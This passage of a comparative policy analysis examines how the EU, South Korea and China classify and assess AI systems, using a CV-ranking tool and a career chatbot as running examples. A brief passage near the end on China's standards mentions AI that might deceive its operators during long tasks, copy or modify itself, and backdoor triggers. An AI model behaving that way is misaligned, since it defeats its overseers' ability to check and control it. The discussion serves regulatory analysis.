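The CV-ranking tool is clearly high-risk. Annex III lists systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is nearly identical to the tool, a system that scores and ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data. Recruiters are free to override the results, but the Commission still classifies the system as high-risk because they use the rankings as a primary input. The CV-ranking tool also profiles applicants, so no exemption is available.

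Simpler versions of the tool have different results.

| Version | Likely class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles people |
| Does the same, but a recruiter must read every CV | High-risk | The purpose is unchanged |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It has a limited function and no material effect on selection |
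| Sorts degrees into standard categories | Exempt | It describes them without judging them |
| Copies exam results into a table the employer can sort | Exempt or outside the list | It presents facts and the employer does the ranking |
| Finds CVs that match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters applicants |

The exempt searchable database is uncomfortably close to the Commission's example of a high-risk recruitment tool. Recruiters using that tool enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and it returns a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "Java" and "five years" may get much the same result.

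The best distinction is probably whether the software determines what counts as a match. A database that finds every CV containing the word "Java" is still a filing system, but one that puts the most "relevant" CVs at the top is ranking applicants. Many search tools sort results by relevance, so a developer could turn an exempt product into a high-risk one by improving its search function.

The Commission's reasoning about the database is not entirely consistent, because it calls the filing of CVs a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The database is exempt under either condition, but the developer has to record which one applies, so the Commission should correct this in the final version.

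### How much doubt remains

The most important unclear phrase is "materially influence". Under the Act's preamble, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no effect on the decision's substance, and therefore none on its outcome. The Commission explains the phrase mostly through examples, including 20 in its recruitment lists. It also uses several other words for the influence that makes a system high-risk, including "appreciably" and "meaningfully", but does not say whether they set the same standard.

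The examples work well for a developer whose product closely resembles one of them, but other developers have to argue by analogy. Suppose a company tests its software by giving the same applications to two groups of recruiters, only one of which has the software, and finds that the groups choose different people for 3 interviews out of 100. This would be good evidence of how much the software influences decisions, but the company still couldn't tell whether 3 in 100 was material. A numerical threshold would settle that, though developers might then design their tests to produce results just below it.

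While the Act was still a proposal, the German organisation appliedAI examined 106 AI systems and could not clearly classify about 40 per cent of them. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the final text and the Commission's examples. Repeating the exercise with the guidelines would test them well, particularly if several lawyers classified each system independently. A high rate of agreement would show that the guidelines had reduced doubt about scope, which the number of examples alone cannot show.

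Even a clear example in the guidelines gives a developer limited protection. The European Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may also update the examples. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach, and the compliance software company Secure Privacy advises developers who depart from it to keep a well-reasoned file.

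The Act also requires member states to take Commission guidelines into account when they lay down penalties, so a developer that closely followed an example could argue for leniency. But it would still have to bring its system into compliance if a court disagreed with the Commission. The guidelines don't cover whether a developer's testing or risk management is good enough, because the Commission has left the requirements for high-risk systems to other guidelines.

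### Whether the guidelines are too broad or too late

The law firm Gowling WLG describes the draft as the clearest indication yet of how regulators will interpret Article 6. This seems right for recruitment software, because a small developer can compare its product with the draft's examples before paying a lawyer and will often find an answer.

Other lawyers are more concerned about the scope. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed, and that the exemptions could be narrower than many developers expect.

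The Commission is only partly responsible for this. The Act itself denies the exemptions to systems that profile people, which includes most tools that evaluate individuals. The Commission also has a reasonable basis for reading the exemptions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The criticism is stronger where the Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk because its developer failed to exclude certain uses. The Act defines intended purpose by what the developer intends and states in its materials, and including a use the developer never mentioned goes considerably further than that.

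The product route has changed since the draft came out. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission relied solely on the Act's own definition of a safety component, and the July amendment replaced that definition. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, the day after the consultation on the draft closed. The final guidelines will have to explain the new wording, including how to distinguish convenience from a danger to health.

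The complaint about timing is easier to assess. The Commission consulted on classification from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Act required it to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that a week before the deadline, the Commission official Renate Nikolay signalled a delay and linked it to the need for legal certainty.

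Under the original timetable, developers would have had six months between the guidelines and the start of the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026, but the draft appeared less than eleven weeks before that date. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that, in the same week, the EU was postponing the duties for listed systems by sixteen months. The postponement greatly reduced the damage from the late guidelines, but companies that had already classified their products without them may have to do the work again.

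The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Before adoption, it has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Board's 18 November meeting without listing the guidelines among its topics, and reports that the next meeting is due in early March. If the Commission still adopts the guidelines by the end of the year, developers of listed systems will have about eleven months to use the final version before their duties begin.

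### The AI Act Service Desk

A developer that can't find its product among the examples can ask the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission runs as part of an online information platform. The platform also lets developers look up the draft guidelines by area, such as recruitment or border control. The Commission plans to collect further practical cases through the Service Desk, so a question about whether a CV database "ranks" its search results could eventually lead to a new example.

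The Service Desk is mainly useful for doubts about scope. It offers informal help, not formal rulings on named systems, and its explanations of non-binding guidelines can hardly be more binding than the guidelines themselves. The Commission also suggests asking the national market surveillance authority. If the CV-ranking tool runs on another company's language model, that authority will normally enforce the Act against the tool's developer, so its answer would be more useful in practice. But the draft guidelines don't commit the authority to answering by a deadline or keeping to its answer later.

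## South Korea: asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact

Developers in South Korea can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the AI Basic Act, whether their system is "high-impact", the Act's most heavily regulated class. Article 33 requires the minister to answer, whereas the EU's Service Desk offers only informal help with such questions. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the first general AI law in the world to come fully into force.

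### What counts as high-impact AI

"High-impact AI" is roughly the Korean equivalent of the EU's high-risk class. A system is high-impact if it operates in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, public services, school assessment, and judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as employment and loan assessments.

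A company that offers high-impact AI must tell users about it in advance. It must also have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users, and put a person in charge of oversight. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) adds that the company must keep records for five years and publish the main points of its plans, along with the supervisor's name and contact details.

The penalties are mild. A company that fails to notify users can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). If a company breaches its other duties, the ministry first orders a correction and can fine the company only if it ignores the order, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

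### Weighing the impact of the CV-ranking tool

The CV-ranking tool clearly operates in a listed area, but it is harder to judge whether its impact is significant. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that a draft of the decree that implements the Act listed three factors: the extent of the system's use, the severity and frequency of the risks to fundamental rights, and the characteristics of the use.

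Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) summarises an early version of the ministry's guidelines on determining high-impact AI. Under that version, developers were to assess how essential the affected rights are and how much the system increases the risk to them. They were to use measurements where possible, but balance them against the system's purpose, functions and context, including its benefits and social acceptability.

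Under these factors, as under the GDPR, the employer with 200,000 applicants would matter more than the one with 200. The developer could measure how often the tool ranks qualified people too low, and could argue that the tool has benefits, such as treating applicants more consistently than tired recruiters do. The factors do not specify how much consistency would make up for a given number of unfair rejections.

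The final guidelines of January 2026 settle most hiring cases much more simply because, as Park reports, they cover only "fully automated hiring". They are broader for loans, and include some reviews that AI significantly influences but does not fully automate. The ministry revised the guidelines a week after releasing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). The ministry has acknowledged that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify as high-impact.

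| How an employer uses the tool | Likely class in South Korea | Likely class under the EU draft |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads every CV | Not high-impact | High-risk |
| A recruiter decides but rarely reads far down the list | Probably not high-impact | High-risk |
| The software rejects the bottom half and a recruiter chooses from the rest | Unclear | High-risk |
| The software selects and rejects applicants without a person | High-impact | High-risk |

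The Korean approach reduces doubt about scope largely by classifying fewer systems as high-impact. This is convenient for developers, but an applicant ranked 300th out of 400 is in much the same position whether the software rejects her or the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications.

It also makes the tool's classification depend on how the employer uses it, though the employer has no duties of its own. The ministry treats a company that uses AI in its own business as a "user", someone the Act protects. Park gives the example of a developer that builds hiring software, a start-up that resells it and a company that hires with it. Under the ministry's interpretation, the developer and the start-up have to protect the hiring company. The Act protects the job applicant, an "affected person", only through an impact assessment that companies must "endeavour" to carry out.

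### Requesting confirmation under Article 33

A company has to review for itself whether its AI system is high-impact before offering it. If necessary, it may then ask the minister to confirm the answer. The request is optional, according to *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, the ministry's guideline on the duties of companies that offer high-impact AI. A company that concludes its system is high-impact can start carrying out those duties without asking the minister first.

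Only an "AI business operator" can make a request. Under the ministry's interpretation, the term covers the tool's developer and a reseller, but not the employer or a rejected applicant. The trade association CCIA (2025) complained that the draft decree used the term too broadly and inconsistently, so a company may first have to work out whether it is an operator. A foreign company above certain thresholds for revenue or Korean users must appoint a domestic representative, whose tasks include making these requests.

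The company submits supporting documents such as an overview of its service. For the CV-ranking tool, the overview would presumably have to explain what happens to low-ranked applicants, because the ministry's answer depends on that. The minister may set up a specialised committee for advice and must then confirm whether the system is high-impact. Article 33 sets no deadline for the confirmation and leaves the rest of the procedure to the decree.

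Article 33 also doesn't state whether the answer binds the ministry or anyone else. Even if the ministry kept to its answer, a court could disagree. This is a real risk for hiring software, because the guidelines limit the high-impact category to full automation, while the Act refers to employment assessments in general. Park argues that the guidelines don't bind the courts and that the ministry has misread which companies the Act covers.

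Article 33 also has no provision for a system that changes after the ministry has confirmed its class. A related rule gives some indication of how the ministry might treat a change. A company that builds a service on another operator's system can rely on the measures that operator has already taken, unless it makes a "major functional change". Under the ministry's guideline, the test is whether the system is still essentially the same, considering its performance, safety, purpose, context of use and reliability. By analogy, the ministry's confirmation would probably still hold after a change to the screen layout. The developer could rely on it much less after adding automatic rejection, and the effect of switching to a new language model is unclear.

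The ministry does not appear to have published how many confirmations companies have requested or how many of those requests it has decided. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether companies use the procedure or how strictly the ministry judges requests.

### The case for and against advance rulings

An advance ruling is useful mainly because it concerns the developer's actual product. For instance, the version of the CV-ranking tool that rejects the bottom half falls between two clear cases, so more published examples of the clear cases won't help its developer. The developer also gets the ruling before spending money on compliance. The authority benefits too, because it learns about new products early and can turn common questions into published examples.

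The value of a ruling depends on what the developer would do without one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its tool is high-impact. Compliance would cost 50 million won, and requesting a ruling would cost 2 million. If the developer did not comply and the ministry found that the tool was high-impact, it would have to pay for compliance anyway, plus the maximum fine of 30 million.

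| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Complies without asking | 50 million won |
| Asks, and complies only if the answer is yes | 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 17 million won |
| Ignores the duty | 0.3 × (50 + 30) = 24 million won × the chance of detection |

A careful developer saves 33 million won by asking the ministry whether its system is high-impact. A careless developer is better off ignoring the duty unless the chance of detection is above 71 per cent, a threshold that would fall to about 10 per cent if the maximum fine were 500 million won. When fines are low, advance rulings therefore mostly save money for companies that would have complied anyway.

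There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on these rulings. Requesting one alerts the authority to a doubtful product, which may deter the companies with the most to hide. Fear of the regulator is one suggested reason why so few companies use prior consultation under the GDPR. The authority usually knows the system only from the company's own description. Each ruling takes staff time and helps only the company that requested it unless the authority publishes it, which may reveal trade secrets.

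An authority can also be biased. The economic model discussed earlier assumes a cautious regulator that approves mainly easy cases. South Korea's ministry seems more likely to be too lenient, because it both promotes the AI industry and enforces the Act. It emphasises "minimum regulation", according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, and its guidelines have already excluded most hiring software. Publishing anonymised rulings with reasons would let outsiders check for either bias.

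### The help desk

Companies can also get informal answers from a help desk that opened on the day the Act took effect. The Korea AI·SW Industry Association runs it with the ministry. It aimed to answer online questions within 72 hours, or within 14 days if they needed in-depth review, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Of Science And ICT Support Desk Receives 172 Inquiries*. For the first ten days, staff replied within 24 hours.

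Digital Today reported that the help desk handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks, 262 by phone and 290 online. About half of the questions concerned the labelling of AI products and content, and 19.6 per cent concerned high-impact status. That is about 57 questions if the percentage covers only online consultations, or 108 if it covers all of them. On 31 March the ministry published a casebook with 20 common questions and a checklist that companies can use themselves.

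This is good evidence that companies want quick, informal answers. The ministry found that they asked more about how the provisions applied to their own situations than about the legal clauses, and general guidance is least useful for questions of that kind.

Consultations fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth. The ministry attributes the fall to companies understanding the law better, which may be partly true. But a new law also produces a rush of questions that companies have saved up for months, and consultations would fall after that rush even if companies understood the law no better. The casebook can't explain the fall, because it came out only at the end of the period.

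The suspension of most enforcement may also have reduced the number of questions. For at least a year, the ministry is generally not imposing fines and will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. This grace period already applied in the first week, so it can't explain the fall by itself. But some companies may have asked at the start, learned that they would generally not be fined for mistakes in 2026, and put the matter off.

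In the first days, 16 of 94 online questions (17 per cent) concerned Article 33. By the end of March, the share on high-impact status was slightly higher, at 19.6 per cent, though the two categories may not match exactly. This share should have fallen if the guidelines had cleared up doubts about high-impact status in particular, so the count of consultations is weak evidence that companies now understand which systems are high-impact.

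Startup Alliance could run a better, more direct test by repeating its December 2025 survey and also asking the companies to classify a few sample systems. In that survey, which Lee cites, 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The number of consultations will be more informative after the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest, because companies will then have more reason to consult the ministry.

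### Voluntary verification and certification

Confirmation under Article 33 reduces doubt about whether a system is high-impact, but not about whether the developer's risk assessment is adequate. Article 30 addresses adequacy, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists its official English title as "support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". The state supports AI organisations that verify their own systems or seek certification, but Article 33 does not require a certificate for confirmation.

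DLA Piper lists development guidebooks that the ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, published in 2023 and 2024. One contains requirements for hiring software and questions for checking it. In its guideline on operator duties, the ministry also expects companies above a certain size to use either an independent internal assessment or outside certification, but the guideline has no legal force. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had asked the government not to make outside certification compulsory.

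A certificate could give the tool's developer useful evidence that its safeguards are adequate, especially if the certifier had tested the rankings. The certificate's legal value is less clear. Article 34 treats a company as compliant if it has taken equivalent measures under certain other laws, but it doesn't mention voluntary certificates. A developer could therefore pay for certification and still have to convince the ministry that its safeguards were sufficient.

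### Proposals to change the Act

The government began to reconsider the Act almost as soon as it took effect. Under a national AI action plan of February 2026, the ministry must prepare amendments, and it has set up a task force. At the end of March, the ministry opened a forum for industry, academics and civil society, according to Jenny Lee (2026), in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

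The plan would make the Act protect affected people, such as job applicants, instead of users. It would divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the companies that use AI. It would also change the decree and guidelines to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact class and identify who is responsible after someone substantially modifies a system. Park describes these proposals favourably, but he sits on the committee that adopted the plan and chaired the group whose draft served as its model.

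These changes would remove some serious doubts about who has to do what. But if the duties moved to employers, many more companies would need to know whether their use of AI was high-impact, and they generally know less about the software than its developer does. The ministry could then receive far more requests for confirmation. None of the proposals Park lists covers how long those companies would wait for an answer or whether they could rely on it.

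Seungmin Helen Lee recommends that the ministry work with the ministries responsible for each sector to define high-impact AI separately for each use. Lee also recommends phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead of extending the grace period. With clearer definitions, fewer companies would need to ask the ministry whether their systems are high-impact, and higher penalties would give those still in doubt a stronger reason to ask.

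## China: filing a security self-assessment before launch

In China, a company usually needs officials to accept its security self-assessment before it can offer a generative AI service to the public. The officials also test the service themselves before the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, adds it to a public register. In the EU, by contrast, most developers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, a procedure called internal control, and the AI Office mainly reviews frontier developers after launch. China also publishes numerical pass marks, so a developer can measure whether its service meets them.

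### Which services must file

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government ministries and agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't cover research, or tools that companies use without offering them to the public.

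Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A draft from April 2023 would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is narrower but vague, and it sets no threshold such as a number of users. Rules from 2022 already used the same phrase to determine which recommendation algorithms companies had to file, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

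The CV-ranking tool is probably outside the Measures, because its developer sells it to employers. If the developer also launched a chatbot that gave career advice to anyone who visited its website, that would be a public service, but it is debatable whether career advice can influence public opinion. Users could ask the chatbot about unemployment or strikes, so a careful developer would file a security self-assessment.

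If the chatbot directly calls another company's model that is already on the register, the developer only has to register the chatbot with the CAC's local office. This removes much of the work, but the developer then depends on a model whose tests it did not run.

### How a filing proceeds

The developer first assesses the service or hires an outside agency to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, explains how. For each provision, the developer records whether the service conforms, does not conform or is not covered, and attaches evidence.

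A developer that fails a provision can still file if it shows that a different measure has the same effect or describes how it plans to meet the requirement later. If the developer did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part must all sign the report.

The developer submits the report through the CAC's local office, normally the provincial one. Much of what outsiders know about the next stage comes from a July 2024 *Financial Times* article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. According to people involved in the process, officials ask the model a large batch of questions and examine its answers. They also look at the training data and safety procedures, and some visit the company's offices, according to a summary by the research firm TrendForce. These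 accounts rely on unnamed sources and predate the current national standard, so the details may have changed.

Once the national regulator completes the filing, it publishes the service in the register. The developer must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

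### The numbers in the guidance

The TC260 document, known as TC260-003, came out in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The two list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
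- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

An answer qualifies only if it contains none of the 31 risks. The main tests are as follows.

| What the assessor tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
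|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% qualify |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% qualify |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% qualify |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |

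A developer also may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords and should update it every week.

The developer writes the test questions itself. The question bank for testing the model's answers should have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can divide the remaining 870 as it likes. The questions the model should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

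Some of these figures are more binding than others. Under TC260-003, the pass marks are requirements, but the sizes of the question banks are recommendations that don't affect the overall result. The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology...* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has only the 90 per cent pass mark and the 5 per cent limit on data sources in its main text. The other figures are in an appendix "for reference", and the "T" in the standard's number means that the whole standard is recommended. But the standard is meant to support filing and testing, so a developer that ignored the appendix would be taking a risk.

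Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. They know what is technically feasible, but they also had an interest in pass marks that their own models could meet. The research centre CSET, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

### An example: two versions of a chatbot

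Suppose the developer of the career-advice chatbot trains its own model and tests two versions.

| Test | Pass mark | Cautious version | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that qualify, out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 912 | 905 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse, out of 300 | At least 285 | 288 | 286 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer, out of 300 | At most 15 | 18 | 12 |
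| Result | | Fails | Passes |

The cautious version fails because it refuses 18 ordinary questions, perhaps including one about the history of the retirement age. The developer loosens the filter, and the adjusted version passes even though slightly more of its answers contain a listed risk. Without the third test, the developer would have had good reason to keep the cautious version.

Luck also matters near the pass mark. If the developer draws its 1,000 questions from a very large pool, a chatbot that gives acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time will fail about 12 per cent of the time. One with a true rate of 89 per cent will pass about 17 per cent of the time, or about 42 per cent if the developer draws three samples and reports only the best. Luck matters much less a little further from the pass mark, and a chatbot with a true rate of 88 per cent has only about a 3 per cent chance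 of passing on a single sample.

A chatbot can also get a high average score despite a serious fault. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 20 have to concern personal information, and about 10 of those would appear in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot that disclosed someone's personal information in all 10 answers could still score 99 per cent.

### What a pass mark can settle

With a numerical pass mark, the chatbot's developer knows when it can stop. Unlike an employer working from the GDPR checklist, it can count the chatbot's failures, fix them and count again. The pass mark narrows the range in the earlier example of firms and fines.

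How much it narrows the range depends on who writes the questions and who judges the answers. Two developers can both score 93 per cent on question banks of very different difficulty. Reviewers also have to decide whether an answer harms "the national image", one of the 31 risks, and they could easily disagree about an answer that mentions high youth unemployment.

Officials can solve the first problem by using their own questions, as they reportedly do in China, but this makes the developer's score a weaker guide to the official result. Publishing the official questions would make the result easier to predict, but developers could then train their models to answer those questions. The national standard already suggests using a bank of test questions to improve a model and then retesting it. If the developer reuses the same questions for its final score, that score will be a poor measure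 of how the model answers new ones.

A regulator could reduce this conflict by publishing the marking rules and some sample answers with reasons, while keeping most of its questions secret. Developers would then know how officials judge a borderline answer.

### Filings, delays and refusals

The register listed 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use filed models. The table combines that notice with figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures in the rows for before 2025 and for March to June 2026 are each the difference between two totals.

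| Period | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–June 2026 | 192 | 117 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Official review before launch can therefore handle hundreds of services a year. The figures don't show how strict the review is, because the notices cover only completed filings. The 497 acceptances could have come from 600 applications or from 5,000, some of them still pending.

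The notices also omit how long each filing took, and neither TC260-003 nor the national standard sets a deadline for the officials. According to TrendForce's summary, a company in Hangzhou failed its first review and needed months of adjustments. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was approved in China only in July 2026, though it had been available in the United States since October 2024. Apple reportedly also needed Chinese partners, Baidu and Alibaba, so the review was probably not the only cause of the delay.

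The guidance suggests some likely grounds for refusal, such as missed pass marks, unsuitable training data or a report without enough evidence. But the regulator's notices don't list refusals or the reasons for them, so a developer that fails can't compare its case with earlier ones, and later applicants can't learn from it. Publishing anonymised decisions would help, as it would in South Korea.

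### What acceptance is worth later

A completed filing lets the developer launch, but it gives little protection if the chatbot later produces an unlawful answer. The Measures allow authorities to inspect a service after the filing and penalise its provider.

A service may also change quickly after officials accept it. Both TC260-003 and the national standard require the developer to organise a new in-house assessment after an important update to the model, but neither specifies when the developer must file again. In September and October 2026, the regulator recorded a filing change for only one service. Developers of more than 1,200 services must have made many more changes than that in two months, so the register is better evidence of what officials once accepted than of what people use now.

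New rules can also add conditions. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect in July 2026 and that the government wants to speed up work on a general AI law. A developer that filed its chatbot in 2025 may have to reconsider whether the chatbot complies, even if it hasn't changed.

The CAC also acts against products after launch. By July 2026, the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree. At the end of August, the register and the local lists together had 1,843 entries. Even if all of those entries were for products caught in the campaign, more than 12,000 of the products would have been neither filed nor registered. Some of those may not have needed to file, but official review before launch still appears to reach only part of the market.

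### Political content and frontier risks

On paper, politics is a fairly small part of the test. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, of which 150 cover these three risks and 450 cover discrimination. Broader categories, such as "false and harmful information", could also include political answers.

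The officials' own questions seem to focus more on politics. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024), which also draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that models have to answer questions about sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. A developer that followed the minimum numbers exactly might therefore test its model on a different mix of questions from the one officials use.

The tests cover some ordinary safety problems, such as content that endangers health, promotes violence or reveals personal data. They are much weaker on the dangers frontier developers worry about. TC260-003 told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

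The 2025 national standard left that passage out. It added checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on users' own devices. These are useful security measures, but they don't test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A refusal test might catch an obviously dangerous request under the heading of terrorism, but it wouldn't show whether the model could deceive its operators during a long task, because the assessor only judges answers to questions.

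The World Internet Conference's November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), goes further by recommending that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, if the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report was written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutes, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Its recommendation isn't binding, but China already has the pre-launch review needed to carry it out.

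However, the current pass marks would not be suitable. A model that passes at 90 per cent can give an unacceptable answer to one question in ten. That failure rate may be tolerable for careless remarks about an occupation, but not for instructions on making a biological weapon.

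## Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems in the European Union

In the EU, the developer of the CV-ranking tool will check for itself that the tool meets the requirements, sign a declaration and start selling. An authority may ask for the technical documentation later. In China, by contrast, officials test a chatbot before its developer can launch it.

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for customers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. An assessor can check many of these requirements directly, for example by confirming that the software keeps logs. Article 9, on risk management, is harder to check because it requires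 a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What Article 9 requires

The developer starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then estimates how serious they are, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the CV-ranking tool, the risks would include ranking women or older applicants too low, and an employer using the ranking as an automatic cut-off even though the instructions forbid it. After the first sale, the developer has to add what it learns from customers to the assessment, for instance that people with career breaks keep ending up near the bottom.

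Article 9 also ranks the countermeasures. The developer must first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then use controls for risks that design can't eliminate, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. A developer that could fix a known bias by retraining its model therefore can't just mention the bias in the manual. The duty doesn't cover risks that neither design nor information can reasonably reduce, such as a recruiter's own prejudice at the interview.

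Before sale, the developer has to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This makes it harder to pick whichever measure gives the best result, though the developer still chooses the metrics and thresholds.

Testing for bias by ethnic origin or disability requires data about ethnic origin or disability, which the GDPR restricts. The 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds Article 4a, which lets developers use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data won't do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. If the tool runs on another company's language model, its developer also needs information that only that company has. The two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs.

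Once this is done, the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or give a figure comparable to China's 90 per cent pass mark.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 assigns each system a procedure, mainly according to why it is high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the possible routes in detail. The table gives the main ones, updated for the 2026 amendment.

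| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including the CV-ranking tool | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the developer prefers | Optional |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Notified body |
| AI in lifts, medical devices, toys and some other products | The product's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |
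| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Sector law, once the EU has added AI requirements to it | Depends on the sector law |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. Special rules apply to biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. If a system is part of a regulated product and its use is also on the list of high-risk uses, the product's procedure applies.

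A developer of hiring software must carry out the conformity assessment itself. It could pay an outside firm to examine its CV-ranking tool, but the firm's report would be private evidence and wouldn't replace the developer's own assessment.

### Internal control and the CE marking

Under Annex VI, the developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act and examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its arrangements for monitoring the AI system after sale match the documentation.

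An employee checking the CV-ranking tool might find a claim in the file that the team had tested the scores for differences by sex and age. She would look for the test results and check that the team set its thresholds before running the tests and that the results came from the version going on sale. Annex VI doesn't require her to be independent of the people who built the tool. A small developer can submit its technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to prepare. It can also simplify parts of its quality management system if it has no partner or linked companies.

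If the tool passes the checks, the developer signs an EU declaration of conformity. It identifies the tool and its developer, states that the tool complies with the Act and lists any harmonised standards the developer relied on. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with data protection law. The developer takes sole responsibility for the declaration and keeps it available to authorities for ten years.

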